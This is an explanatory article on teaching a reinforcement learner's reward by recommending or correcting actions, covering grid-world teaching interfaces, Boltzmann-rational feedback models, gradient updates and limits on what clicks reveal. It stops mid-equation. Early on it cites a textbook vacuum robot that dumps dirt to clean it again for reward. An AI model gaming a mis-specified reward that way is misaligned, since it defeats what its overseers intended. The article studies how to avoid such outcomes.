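# Teaching a Reward by Pointing at Actions: What Interfaces Show, What Feedback Conveys, and How Well People Teach

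## How a person can teach a reward to a machine

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number assigned to what happens, usually by a rule that a programmer writes. A person can also teach the reward by commenting on single actions that the program takes or would take. The program then works out the numbers from her comments.

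Researchers often study this kind of teaching on a small grid of tiles. Some tiles are good to step on, some are bad, and the rest do not matter. The person, or teacher, knows which is which. The program, or learner, starts with a guess about every tile, many of them wrong. The teacher is not allowed to type in the right numbers. She can only point at moves, with feedback such as "go up from this tile" or "that last step was a mistake." In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a game like this in which the teacher clicks on arrows.

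### Why point at moves instead of writing the reward down

The restriction is artificial on a grid, where the teacher could state the right numbers in a minute, but it stands in for tasks where she could not. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) observes that users can easily define a reward for winning at Go but struggle to define one for driving a car, partly because nobody foresees everything the car might do. A reward that leaves something out can lead to very bad behavior. In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that in many real problems defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself.

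Recognising a mistake is easier than anticipating it. An owner who would never have thought to forbid the dumping can see that it is wrong when it happens. She can also judge tasks that she could not perform herself. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very inhuman shape, which a person may be unable to control even though she can recognise good behaviour. She does not need to program, either. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) points to animal trainers, who teach dogs complex behaviour with very simple positive and negative signals.

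A reward also settles what to do on tiles where the teacher has given no feedback, whereas a memorised list of approved moves covers only the tiles where she has. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Learning a reward can also save the teacher work. Some learners need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person can watch, so Christiano and colleagues fit a reward to a limited number of human judgements and let the program practise against that.

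### From a reward to a policy

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state *s* is the situation the learner is in, here a tile, and an action *a* is a move available there. Moves can fail, so transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that a move leads to each possible next tile s′. In the eight-by-eight maps that Yuan and colleagues use with a machine as teacher, a move reaches its target 80% of the time, leads to another neighbouring tile 18% of the time and ends the game in the remaining 2%. The reward *r* is the number that the learner collects, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A policy is a rule for which action the learner takes in each state, and it can be drawn on the grid as an arrow on every tile.

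Papers differ in what they assign the reward to. Yuan and colleagues assign it to the tile the learner arrives on, which suits a grid with good and bad tiles. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, assign it to the state and action together.

Two further quantities turn rewards into choices. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from tile *s* onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the learner first makes the move *a* and then carries on with its policy. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation ties the two together:

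Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s′) + γ · V(s′) ), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) on that tile

The sum is over the tiles the move might lead to. A move's value is the reward on the next tile plus that tile's discounted value, and a tile's value is the value of its best move. For a learner that follows another policy, V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each move.

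In a small example, four tiles, A, B, C and D, sit in a row. The learner can step left or right, every step succeeds, and the walk ends on A or D. Arriving on A gives a reward of 1, arriving on D gives 6, and arriving on B or C gives nothing. The discount γ is 0.5. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe value iteration, the simplest way to solve the Bellman equation, which applies the equation to every tile repeatedly until the values stop changing. The values settle when γ is below 1 because distant rewards shrink geometrically. All values start at zero. After the first pass, B has a value of 1, for the step onto A, and C has a value of 6, for the step onto D. After the second pass, B has a value of 3, because a step right gives no immediate reward but leads to C, whose value of 6 is multiplied by 0.5. A third pass changes nothing.

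Now give the learner one wrong guess. It has A right, at 1, but takes D to be worth 1 as well.

| Move | Q under the teacher's reward (A = 1, D = 6) | Q under the learner's estimate (A = 1, D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| B, left | 1 | 1 |
| B, right | 3 | 0.5 |
| C, left | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C, right | 6 | 1 |

Under the teacher's reward, both arrows point right. Under the learner's estimate, the arrow on C is still correct, but the one on B points left, towards the nearer reward. So a wrong number on D can produce a wrong arrow two tiles away. The arrows also depend on the discount factor. With γ below one sixth, the arrow on B would point left even under the teacher's reward, because the reward on D would be discounted to less than the nearer one. A teacher who discounts future rewards less than the learner does may therefore ask for moves that the learner can only explain with a wrong reward.

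### From actions back to a reward

The learner has to work backward, from moves to the reward behind them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They call its persistent difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Suppose the teacher says "on B, go right", and the learner already knows that B and C are worth nothing and that both ends are good. The learner can then infer only that D is worth at least twice as much as A. Values of 1 for A and 6 for D fit, and so do 100 and 600. If the ends need not be good, a harmful A and a worthless D also fit.

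People also slip. A learner that took every click as proof of the best move could find no reward at all to fit two clicks that contradict each other. Most methods therefore assume a teacher who chooses better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially with their value. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp( α · Q(s, a) ) / Σ exp( α · Q(s, a′) )

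Here *R* is the reward the teacher has in mind, the action values come from that reward, and the sum runs over all the moves a′ available on the tile. The number α, which many papers write as β, measures how reliable the teacher is. When α is zero, she picks at random, and the larger it is, the more consistently she picks the best move. With α at 1, a teacher with the true reward in mind recommends "right" on B with probability 0.88, compared with 0.38 if she had the learner's estimate in mind.

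That difference is what the learner can use. In its Bayesian form, inverse reinforcement learning weighs each candidate reward by how well it predicts what the teacher did:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) · Π P(a | s, R)

The product runs over all her choices, and P(R) is how plausible the reward was before she made them. A learner that began with even odds between the two rewards would have odds of about 70 to 30 in favour of the true one after that single click. Yuan and colleagues' learner keeps one estimate of the reward, rather than odds over many, and shifts it a little with each click in the direction that makes the click more probable.

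Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a principled case for the Boltzmann rule. They derive it for a person who settles for options within some margin of the best, as the rule that assumes the least about her choices beyond that margin. It is still a strong assumption about people. It makes mistakes likely where two moves are nearly tied and rare where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, and it supposes that the teacher judges the consequences of each move correctly on the whole. Someone who consistently misjudges a certain kind of tile does not make the random mistakes the rule assumes, and the learner will treat her mistakes as information about the reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

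### The teaching loop

Teaching goes in rounds. The learner displays its reward estimate, or the behaviour that follows from it. The teacher picks a state and comments on an action there. The learner uses her comment to form a new estimate, the display changes, and she looks again.

On the row of four tiles, the first display shows A and D in the same colour, with an arrow pointing left on B. The teacher picks B and says "right". Suppose the learner responds by raising D to 1.6 and lowering A to 0.9. The colours change, but the arrow does not, because a step right from B is now worth 0.8 and a step left 0.9. A teacher who could see only the arrows might conclude that her click had done nothing. A few clicks later the learner has D at 2.1 and A at 1, and the arrow turns. Every arrow is now correct, but the estimate is still far off, since D should be 6. If the teacher comments only on wrong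 arrows, she now has nothing to comment on. The remaining error does not affect the learner's moves until the layout changes. If someone adds one more empty tile between C and D, the correct move on B is still to the right, but the learner goes left again.

The display shapes what a person can teach. Metz and colleagues note that an accurate account of a model's behaviour is often hard to understand, and that the simplifications that make it readable also make it somewhat less accurate. A designer can show nearly everything on a toy grid, but has no such map for a household robot.

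A person's choice of which state to comment on can also carry information. Metz and colleagues separate reactive feedback, in which the system chooses the case to ask about, from proactive feedback, in which the person decides where to comment. If she was free to comment on any state and chose B, she probably thought B mattered, and her silence about C may mean that she was content with it. A learner that treats her examples as randomly chosen ignores this information.

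### Ways of pointing at an action

Najar and Chetouani divide what a teacher says about actions into guidance, which concerns actions still to come, and feedback, which concerns actions already taken. They distinguish both from demonstration, in which the teacher carries out the task herself. A useful test from Jeon and colleagues is to ask what options the teacher was choosing among and what behaviour each option stands for.

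Recommending an action is the most direct form. When the teacher says "On B, go right," she chooses one move over all the others on that tile. The learner need not be on B at the time, so she can give advice about situations it has not yet met. Yuan and colleagues use this form.

With evaluative feedback, the learner acts first, and the teacher marks the action as good or bad without naming a better one. Rejecting one of two possible moves recommends the other, but rejecting one of four leaves three possibilities. A bigger problem is that the teacher needs a standard for "good". One possible standard is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the learner's current policy would get on average in that state. While the learner on B always goes left, a step right has an advantage of 2, because it is worth 3 and going left is worth 1. Once the learner always goes right,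 the same step has an advantage of zero. A teacher who judged by advantage would therefore praise the step at first and later give no feedback, even though the reward had not changed. MacGlashan and colleagues note that she would have to see the learner's policy to judge this way exactly; in practice she estimates it by watching the learner. Jeon and colleagues use a different standard, interpreting a punishment as a sign that the teacher expected something better, which the learner may never have observed.

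Corrective feedback replaces a wrong action with a better one. For example, if the learner stepped left from B, the teacher indicates that it should have gone right. This conveys at least as much information as a rejection and a recommendation together. Najar and Chetouani point out that many papers use the word "feedback" for both evaluation and correction, which makes their claims hard to compare.

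The teacher can also accept or reject a whole plan. The learner shows a path, or starts along it, and she lets it continue or stops it. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it finish what it was about to do and having it stay where it is from that moment on. One click covers many moves, which saves effort when the plan is sound. But when she rejects a path of ten steps, her click doesn't show which step she objected to, so the learner may lower its estimate for tiles that were good.

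## What the teacher sees on the screen and can point at

Which of these comments a teacher can make depends on her screen. It might offer a button for every possible move or only a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and it might show all of the learner's guesses or only what the learner does. The screen that Yuan and colleagues built for their human teachers shows a great deal but leaves the teacher very little to decide.

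### The grid on the screen

The teachers were twenty university students working through a notebook page in a web browser. Each taught five maps of five by five tiles, and every tile was good, bad or neutral. The maps for machine teachers are larger, and each tile usually has its own random reward between −2 and 2. The researchers used smaller, simpler maps for the students to spare them effort.

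A student sees four things on the screen. The true map shows the rewards she has to teach, with one colour for each kind of tile, and stays the same throughout.

The learner's reward map covers the same 25 tiles, but the program colours each tile according to the learner's current estimate. The estimates are continuous numbers, so the colours shade gradually from bad to good. The learner starts with random estimates, so its first map usually looks nothing like the true one. The students saw the colour scale during the introduction and could see the learner's map throughout the session.

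Another map shows the learner's policy as arrows. The program computes the arrows by running value iteration on the learner's current estimates, so they would be correct if those estimates were correct.

Finally, the student gets ten arrows to choose from. In every round, the program picks ten tiles at random and draws an arrow on each to show which way the learner should go from there. The student clicks the arrow she thinks will help the learner most. Her click means "if you are on this tile, go this way." The program then updates the learner's maps and draws ten new arrows.

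Yuan and colleagues use red for good tiles and blue for bad ones in the main text, but the reverse in the appendix on the human study. Red is probably the good colour, because in the larger maps they use it for positive rewards and describe the red tiles as the targets of all their neighbours. Anyone rebuilding the study would have to settle this first, since a student who had the colours reversed would misread every mistake on the learner's map.

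In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a student's first click made the learner raise its estimate for the tile the arrow pointed to and lower its estimates for the tile where the arrow started and the tiles around it. The click therefore recoloured several tiles, including some the student may not have been thinking about. The students had a short warm-up to get used to how the learner reacts.

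A machine teacher in the same project receives the learner's estimate for every tile as a number. A human teacher sees the same estimates as colours on a map, which is less precise because nobody can tell from a shade whether an estimate is 0.50 or 0.55.

### Why the screen needs both colours and arrows

Suppose three tiles, L, M and R, lie in a row. The learner stands on M, and the walk ends when the learner steps onto L or R. The value of a step is therefore the reward the learner expects on the tile it steps onto. The colour scale runs from −1 for the worst tiles to 1 for the best. The last column of the table uses the Boltzmann rule with α = 1.

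| Estimate for L | Estimate for R | What the colours look like | Arrow on M | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | Nearly the same shade | Right | 51% |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | Nearly the same shade | Left | 49% |
| −0.90 | 0.90 | Close to opposite ends of the scale | Right | 86% |

If L is at 0.50 and R at 0.55, the difference is one fortieth of the whole colour scale. A teacher would struggle to see it, even if the two values were swapped. The arrow on M distinguishes the two cases by pointing right in the first and left in the second. Yuan and colleagues say they included the policy arrows so that the teacher can tell which of two similar-looking neighbours the learner prefers.

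The arrow doesn't show how strong the preference is. It points right whenever R's estimate is higher, whether by 0.05 or by 1.8, so the teacher reading the learner's arrows faces the same degeneracy as the learner reading her clicks. Suppose L is a bad tile and R a good one, and the learner's estimates are 0.50 for L and 0.55 for R. A teacher who saw only the arrow would find nothing wrong on M. The colours would show her that the learner rates L as fairly good and that a small change to either estimate could reverse the arrow.

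A designer could print the probabilities next to the moves instead. The teacher could then tell a 51% preference from an 86% one, but could not work out the estimates, since estimates of −0.90 and 0.90 give the same 86% as −0.80 and 1.

An arrow doesn't always point to the neighbouring tile that the learner rates highest, because it reflects everything the learner expects to collect in that direction, including rewards further on. Suppose the row continues past R to a tile that the learner rates at 1, the walk now ends there instead of on R, and the discount factor is 0.5. With L at 0.55 and R at 0.50, a step left is worth 0.55 and a step right is worth 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The arrow on M points right, although the learner rates L above R. This can easily happen on a map of 25 tiles, and the teacher needs the colours to notice it.

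### The arrows on offer already point the right way

The screen therefore shows two sets of arrows. The policy arrows show where the learner would go, and the ten arrows the student can choose from show where it should go. By comparing them, she can find a tile where the learner would make a mistake. The program has already drawn the correct move, so she only decides which tile to comment on.

This means a careless student can choose an arrow that teaches very little, but she cannot send the learner towards a bad tile by mistake. The study therefore measures how well people choose among correct examples, but not whether they can name a good move, which most other ways of teaching would require.

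A correct arrow can still omit an equally good action. If a good tile lies diagonally from the learner, going up first may be exactly as good as going right first, but a single arrow can show only one of these routes. When the student clicks on the arrow, the learner makes that route more probable than the other, and so learns a preference that is not in the true map.

The random draw also limits which tiles she can choose. Each tile has a 40% chance of being among the ten in any round. If the learner's arrow is wrong on only one tile, that tile is missing 60% of the time. If it is wrong on three tiles, all three are missing about 20% of the time. The student must then pick an arrow on a tile where the learner would already go the right way. This can still turn a 51% preference into a firmer one, but she needs the colours to find a tile where the preference is weak.

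The teacher also cannot say directly that a tile is bad. She can recommend moves that lead away from it, and the learner has to work out the reason.

The biggest limitation is that the program needs the true map, or at least the correct moves, to draw the ten arrows. Researchers can supply these in an experiment because they invented the map. But a household robot that already had the right move for every situation would have nothing left to learn from its owner. The setup still suits Yuan and colleagues' question, because it shows exactly which nine arrows the student turned down, and one of the study's two learners also draws conclusions from those.

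### Recordings in place of a map

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, trained learners to drive on a simulated highway, where 35 numbers describe the situation at each moment, and to play Atari video games, where the learner sees a stack of images. These tasks have too many states to show an arrow in each one on a screen, so the teacher watches a short video of what the learner did. In *Reinforcement Learning via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010), users also review the learner's past trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and label actions as good or bad.

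Recordings hide some of what a map would show. Take the learner from the row A, B, C, D that believes D is worth 1 when it is worth 6. A recording that starts on B shows one step left onto A and then ends. A teacher can see that this was a mistake, but not whether the learner overrates A or underrates D. On a coloured map, she would notice that D has the wrong shade. The recording also gives her no chance to comment on C, because the learner never goes there. The learners in the study by Jiang and colleagues choose a random action only 1% of the time while collecting recordings, so their teachers mostly see what the learners already prefer to do.

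On the other hand, a recording shows the consequences of actions. Someone who watches a car change lanes too late also sees the crash, whereas a teacher looking at arrows has to imagine where they lead. This matters more when the task is harder to picture. Most people can follow a few arrows on a grid, but hardly anyone could predict from a list of preferred actions what would happen ten seconds later on a highway with 40 other vehicles.

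### Letting the teacher supply the action

When the right answer isn't built into the program, the teacher has to provide it. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, she sees a segment of 25 steps from an Atari game or 10 steps from the highway task. If she is happy with all the actions, she passes. Otherwise she can select one step and give a better action for it. The video plays in the top left corner, the option to pass is next to it, and she enters her correction in separate windows. She does not need to have played the game. Before she starts, she gets a page of instructions and an example video.

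This gives her far more to choose from than the ten arrows on the grid. Pong has six possible actions, so each step in a segment has five alternatives to what the learner did. Over 25 steps, that makes 125 possible corrections, plus the pass.

With that freedom, she can express preferences that nobody wrote into a reward. Jiang and colleagues compared two Pong players, one trained on the game's score and one that also learned from 500 human labels. The first tends to catch the ball with the corner of the paddle, while the second uses a larger part of it, which the researchers describe as more human-like. A student using the grid could not have conveyed such a preference, because she can only repeat what the program has drawn.

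The teacher can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues planned for this by also giving the learner a rough reward written in advance. The learner uses both this reward and the teacher's corrections to adjust its action values, and does not try to recover the teacher's reward. In simulations with an artificial teacher, the learner still performed well as long as the researchers replaced fewer than a quarter of the corrections with random actions.

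Timing also matters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), a trainer, either a person or another program, advises the learner on which action to take in a given state. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on a game, where the adviser could undo an action. A robot may break an object, which can't be undone. They also caution that inconsistent advice can do so much harm that the learner would be better off practising alone.

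Some interfaces let the teacher show how strongly she approves or disapproves. Metz and colleagues describe an early interface by Thomaz and Breazeal in which the user gives a reward by dragging the mouse. The direction of the drag makes the reward positive or negative, and the length sets its size. A click on an arrow gives the learner the same signal whether the teacher is correcting a serious mistake or a minor one.

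### Choosing the state

Jiang and colleagues split the choice of state between the program, which picks segments at random, and the teacher, who picks the step within a segment. They argue that this takes her less effort than methods that require her to respond every time the learner goes wrong. The random choice of segments is a weak point, however, and they expect a better selection method to reduce the number of corrections needed. If the learner does everything right in a segment, the teacher spends time on it and the only feedback is a pass.

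*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) provides a kit for building feedback screens, which researchers can use to compare such arrangements by switching its parts on or off. Users can rate a recorded episode with a slider, drag several episodes into order, or brush over a region of an image to mark it as important. They can also stop at a single step and suggest another action. In one example, the learner makes an unnecessary turn, and the user selects that moment and corrects it. With only ranking switched on and two episodes on the screen, the tool reproduces the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used.

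The experimenter also decides whether the user or the program chooses which episodes to view. Users can browse all the recordings, or the program can serve episodes at random, move gradually from poor to good behaviour to imitate an improving learner, or select episodes on which the current reward estimate does badly. A session can switch between these methods halfway through. Metz and Lindner's team had not yet run a large study with the tool when they published it, so their work shows how many designs are possible but not which works best.

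| Interface | What it shows | What the teacher can point at | Who picks the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The true map, the learner's reward map and its policy arrows | One of ten arrows, all pointing the right way | The program draws ten tiles at random and the teacher picks one |
| Judah and colleagues | Trajectories that the learner has been through | Actions, which she labels good or bad | The teacher, within the trajectories she reviews |
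| Jiang and colleagues | A short video of the learner's behaviour | One step, for which she gives a better action, or a pass for the whole segment | The program picks the segment and the teacher picks the step |
| RLHF-Blender, by Metz and colleagues | Recorded episodes, with optional hints and extra views | Episodes, single steps or regions of an image | The teacher or the program, as the experimenter decides |

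The last column matters because a state the teacher chose freely can itself carry information. In their later survey, Metz and colleagues describe the probability distribution over what a person comments on as known when the program picks the state and unknown when the person does. The ten arrows on the grid combine the two cases. Every tile had the same known chance of being offered, but explaining which of the ten the student chose requires a theory of the student.

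A teacher who is free to comment on anything may face thousands of recorded steps with no idea where to start. To help her, RLHF-Blender can mark episodes where feedback might have a large effect, give visual hints that encourage her to correct particular actions, and show an estimate of how good her feedback has been so far. The survey notes that when people have to invent an example from nothing, a starting point helps them give useful feedback but may also influence what they produce. Highlighted episodes could influence a teacher in the same way, since she may comment on one because she judged it important or just because it was highlighted.

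## What one recommended action tells the learner about the reward

When a student clicks an arrow, the learner has to update its reward estimates for the whole map from one tile and one direction. Yuan and colleagues took their method from *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017), which was meant for machines that watch a person over a long period, such as a service robot that adapts to its user. Such a robot can't store everything it has seen, so it adjusts its reward estimate after each action and then discards the action. On the grid, the learner treats a click as if it had watched the student make that move.

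### From a click to new numbers

The learner first works out how probable the recommendation was. It computes the action values Q from its current reward estimate and puts them into the Boltzmann rule, which gives P(a | s), the probability that the teacher recommends action *a* in state *s*. It then takes the logarithm, which turns the rule's fraction into a difference and makes the next step easier:

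ℓ = α · Q(s, a) − log Σ exp( α · Q(s, a′) )

Anything that raises ℓ also raises the probability of the click. So for every tile *j*, the learner calculates how much ℓ would change if it raised its estimate r(j) slightly. This is the gradient:

∂ℓ/∂r(j) = α · ( ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(j) − Σ P(a′ | s) · ∂Q(s, a′)/∂r(j) )

The first term in the brackets is how much tile *j* matters to the value of the recommended move. The second is how much it matters to the available moves on average, weighted by how probable each one was. Finally, the learner takes one step uphill, where η is the step size:

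new r(j) = old r(j) + η · ∂ℓ/∂r(j)

Two equations in the supplement to the paper by Yuan and colleagues need correcting before they are used in a program. The second term of the equation for ℓ is printed as log Σ α · Q(s, a′), without the exponential, so it is undefined when every action value is zero. Li and Burdick give the correct form, which is used above. The equation for Q starts with a maximum over actions that should not be there, because the action is already fixed.

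### One click on one tile

This example uses the row L, M, R again, with the learner on M. This time the estimates for L and R start at 0, and α and η are both 1.

At first the learner gives each move a probability of 0.5. When the teacher clicks "go right", the gradient for R is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the gradient for L is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The estimates change to 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going right rises to 0.73. The table shows what happens if she keeps clicking the same arrow.

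| Clicks on "go right" | Estimate for L | Estimate for R | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 10 | −1.51 | 1.51 | 0.95 |

Each repeated click changes the estimates less than the one before, because it moves each estimate by one minus the probability the learner already gave the recommended move. A click that contradicts the learner's estimates changes them much more. If L had started at 1 and R at −1, the learner would have given "right" a probability of 0.12, and one click would have moved each estimate by 0.88.

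The designer chooses the step size. Yuan and colleagues used 0.001 with their machine teachers, over about 2,000 rounds. At that step size, the first click in the table would have moved each estimate by 0.0005, a change too small to see on a coloured map.

The estimates in the table never settle, because every click on "right" moves them further apart, though by less each time. They would stop moving apart only if the teacher sometimes clicked "left" by mistake, as the rule assumes she does. If R is really worth 2 more than L, a Boltzmann-rational teacher recommends "left" about 12% of the time. Once the learner's estimates also differ by 2, each "right" moves them apart a little, each "left" moves them back a lot, and the two balance on average.

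The students in the grid study could not make this mistake, because every arrow they could choose pointed in a correct direction. The difference in reward that the learner infers between two tiles therefore depends partly on how often a student clicked, not only on how much better one tile is.

### Only differences come through

Adding 5 to both estimates doesn't change the learner's behavior, because both exponentials in the Boltzmann rule grow by the same factor, which cancels. The click "go right" therefore fits a choice between a good tile and a neutral one just as well as a choice between a neutral tile and a bad one. In the table, the two estimates always add up to zero because they did at the start.

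The same thing happens on a whole map if every move is equally likely to end the game, as on the eight-by-eight maps. Adding a constant to the rewards of all 64 tiles changes the value of every move by the same amount, so no click can shift the average of the learner's estimates from its random starting value. Yuan and colleagues measure success partly by the distance between the learner's estimates and the true rewards. Some of that distance may come from the difference between the average estimate and the average true reward, which no teacher can remove.

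On a grid, the arrows can hide errors other than a constant added to every tile's estimate. If the tiles are coloured like a chessboard and every move takes the learner to a neighbouring tile, each move leads to a tile of the other colour. If the learner's estimates are 1 too high on all the white tiles, the error affects all the moves available on a tile equally, so every arrow is still correct and a teacher looking at the arrows would find nothing to correct.

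The reward's scale is also uncertain, since the rule uses only α times the difference in value. A difference of 2 with α at 1 predicts the same clicks as a difference of 1 with α at 2. The learner has to assume a value for α, and Li and Burdick use 1 when they have no information about the person.

### Rewards further along the path

Now suppose R leads to one more tile, F, where the walk ends, and the discount factor is 0.5. A step to the right is worth r(R) + 0.5 · r(F). If all estimates start at 0, the click "go right" raises the estimate for R by 0.5 and for F by 0.25, and lowers the estimate for L by 0.5. F's estimate rises half as much as R's because F contributes half as much to the value of the move. The probability of going right rises to 0.75.

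The learner can't tell from this click whether R or F is the good tile. Suppose L is worth 0. The step to the right is worth 1 if R is worth 1 and F is worth 0, if R is worth 0 and F is worth 2, or if R is worth −1 and F is worth 4. In the last case, R is a bad tile that the teacher wants the learner to cross to reach F, but her click has raised the learner's estimate of R more than its estimate of F. To help the learner tell them apart, she needs an arrow on another tile from which it can reach F without crossing R.

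Credit also falls quickly with distance. At a discount of 0.5, a tile ten steps down the path gets about a five-hundredth of the first tile's credit, so a distant reward is much easier to teach by clicking near it.

Most tiles on a map offer a choice of where to go next, which makes the gradient harder to calculate. Suppose the learner on R can go either to F or to another final tile, G. The value of R's future is then the larger of the two rewards. If both are 0 and the learner raises F by 0.1, the larger one rises by 0.1. If it lowers F by 0.1, nothing changes, because G is now the better choice. So the gradient has no single value at that point. Li and Burdick solve this by replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation:

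max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ ( 1/k ) · log Σ exp( k · aᵢ )

For the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, this gives 1.85 when k is 1 and 1.001 when k is 10. Larger values of k bring it closer to the true maximum of 1.

This is the other formula to correct in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. They divide by n, the index of the last value in the list, instead of by k. For the same four values, numbered from 0 to 3, their printed version gives 3.34 when k is 10, and the result gets worse as k grows. It is probably a misprint, because the gradient equations that follow are consistent with dividing by k.

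Those equations, the Bellman gradient, carry the effect of a click to later states:

∂Q(s, a)/∂r(j) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( [1 if s′ is tile j, otherwise 0] + γ · ∂V(s′)/∂r(j) )

∂V(s)/∂r(j) = Σ w(a | s) · ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(j), where w(a | s) = exp( k · Q(s, a) ) / Σ exp( k · Q(s, a′) )

The learner solves them by repeated updates, much as in value iteration. The result for each tile *j* is the expected number of times the learner lands on tile *j* after making the move, with later visits discounted. So the estimate for a tile rises if the recommended move would take the learner there more, or sooner, than its moves do on average, and falls if it would take the learner there less.

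The weights *w* depend on what the learner already believes, and this can mislead it. Suppose it rates F at 1 and G at 0, and k is 10. The teacher clicks "go right" on M because she knows that G is good and F is worthless. The learner expects to go on to F, so her correct advice strengthens its mistake, raising F from 1 to 1.19 and leaving G almost unchanged. A smaller k would give G some of the credit but would make the values less accurate. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that learning can get stuck on an estimate that no small change improves. They therefore start from several random estimates and keep the one that fits the actions best. A student who teaches one map at a time sees only one start, and would have to notice the problem and click on R.

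The visit counts also help explain the example click from the students' screen, which raised the tile the arrow pointed to and lowered the starting tile and its other neighbours. On the middle tile of a map where all estimates are equal, each of the four moves has probability 0.25. Counting only the first step and ignoring failed moves, a click raises the target by 0.75 and lowers the other three neighbours by 0.25 each.

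The reason the source tile's estimated reward falls is less obvious. On that uniform map it would not change, because the learner would be equally likely to return to the source from any neighbour. But the students' learners started with random estimates. If the learner would return to the source after most moves but carry on elsewhere after the recommended one, the source's estimate falls, which is not evidence that the source is a bad tile. If the example shows the teacher-aware learner, the nine arrows the student did not choose also affected the colours.

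### What perfect clicks would leave open

More clicks solve only some of these problems. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even a learner that has seen enough clicks to know exactly how often the teacher recommends each move on each tile cannot detect two kinds of change to the reward.

The first, potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ to every state. It then adds γ · Φ(s′) to the reward for each step and subtracts Φ(s), where s is the state the learner leaves and s′ is the state it reaches. The learner loses on its next step what it gained on arrival, so the long-run value of every move available in a state changes by the same amount.

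The second, S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of a single move. If a move succeeds 80% of the time, adding 1 to the reward for success and subtracting 4 from the reward for failure leaves the move's average reward unchanged.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this ambiguity is harmless if the learner stays in the environment where it was taught and the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, because every reward that fits the clicks then ranks all policies in the same order.

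The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the move above starts to succeed every time, nothing offsets the extra 1 for success. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the transition probabilities, even in one state, can make the learned reward's best policy wrong. Almost any change in the discount factor can do the same. This weakens one of the main reasons for learning a reward, which is that it should still apply when the task changes.

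Skalse and Abate's proofs allow the reward to depend on the state the learner leaves, the action and the state it reaches. A learner with one number per tile has fewer possible rewards to tell apart, so it avoids much of this ambiguity, but not all of it. If someone adds a button for standing still to the chessboard map, a learner whose white tiles are 1 too high may stop on a white tile when it should keep walking. They also cite earlier work in which combining information from several environments narrowed down the possible rewards, which suggests that teaching on more than one layout could help.

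Skalse and Abate find that the learner can have the wrong value for the Boltzmann rule's α and still rank all policies correctly. If the teacher departs from the rule in other ways, the learner can still find the best policy as long as she recommends the best moves more often than any others, but it may misjudge how the other policies compare. The correct arrows in the grid study roughly fit this case, since they show which move is best but not by how much.

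Mistakes about the discount factor or about where moves lead are more serious, and even small ones can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate, although the standard model assumes they do. The program protected the students from this by drawing the arrows, but a teacher who has to name the move herself has no such protection.

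### Correcting the policy directly

A learner can also use a correction without inferring the reward behind it. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, from 2015, does this for actions that vary by degree, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The teacher watches and occasionally says "more" or "less", without having to know the correct angle.

Its acronym, COACH, causes confusion because it also stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for learning from approval and disapproval. The name "Deep COACH" is ambiguous too. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses it for a deep-learning extension of the corrective method, while *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for an extension of MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm.

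Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, describe how the corrective method works. The policy computes its action as a weighted sum of features φ(s) that describe the state. When the teacher gives a signal *h*, which is 1 for "more" and −1 for "less", the learner changes the weights θ:

new θ = old θ + ( |H(s)| + c ) · h · e · φ(s)

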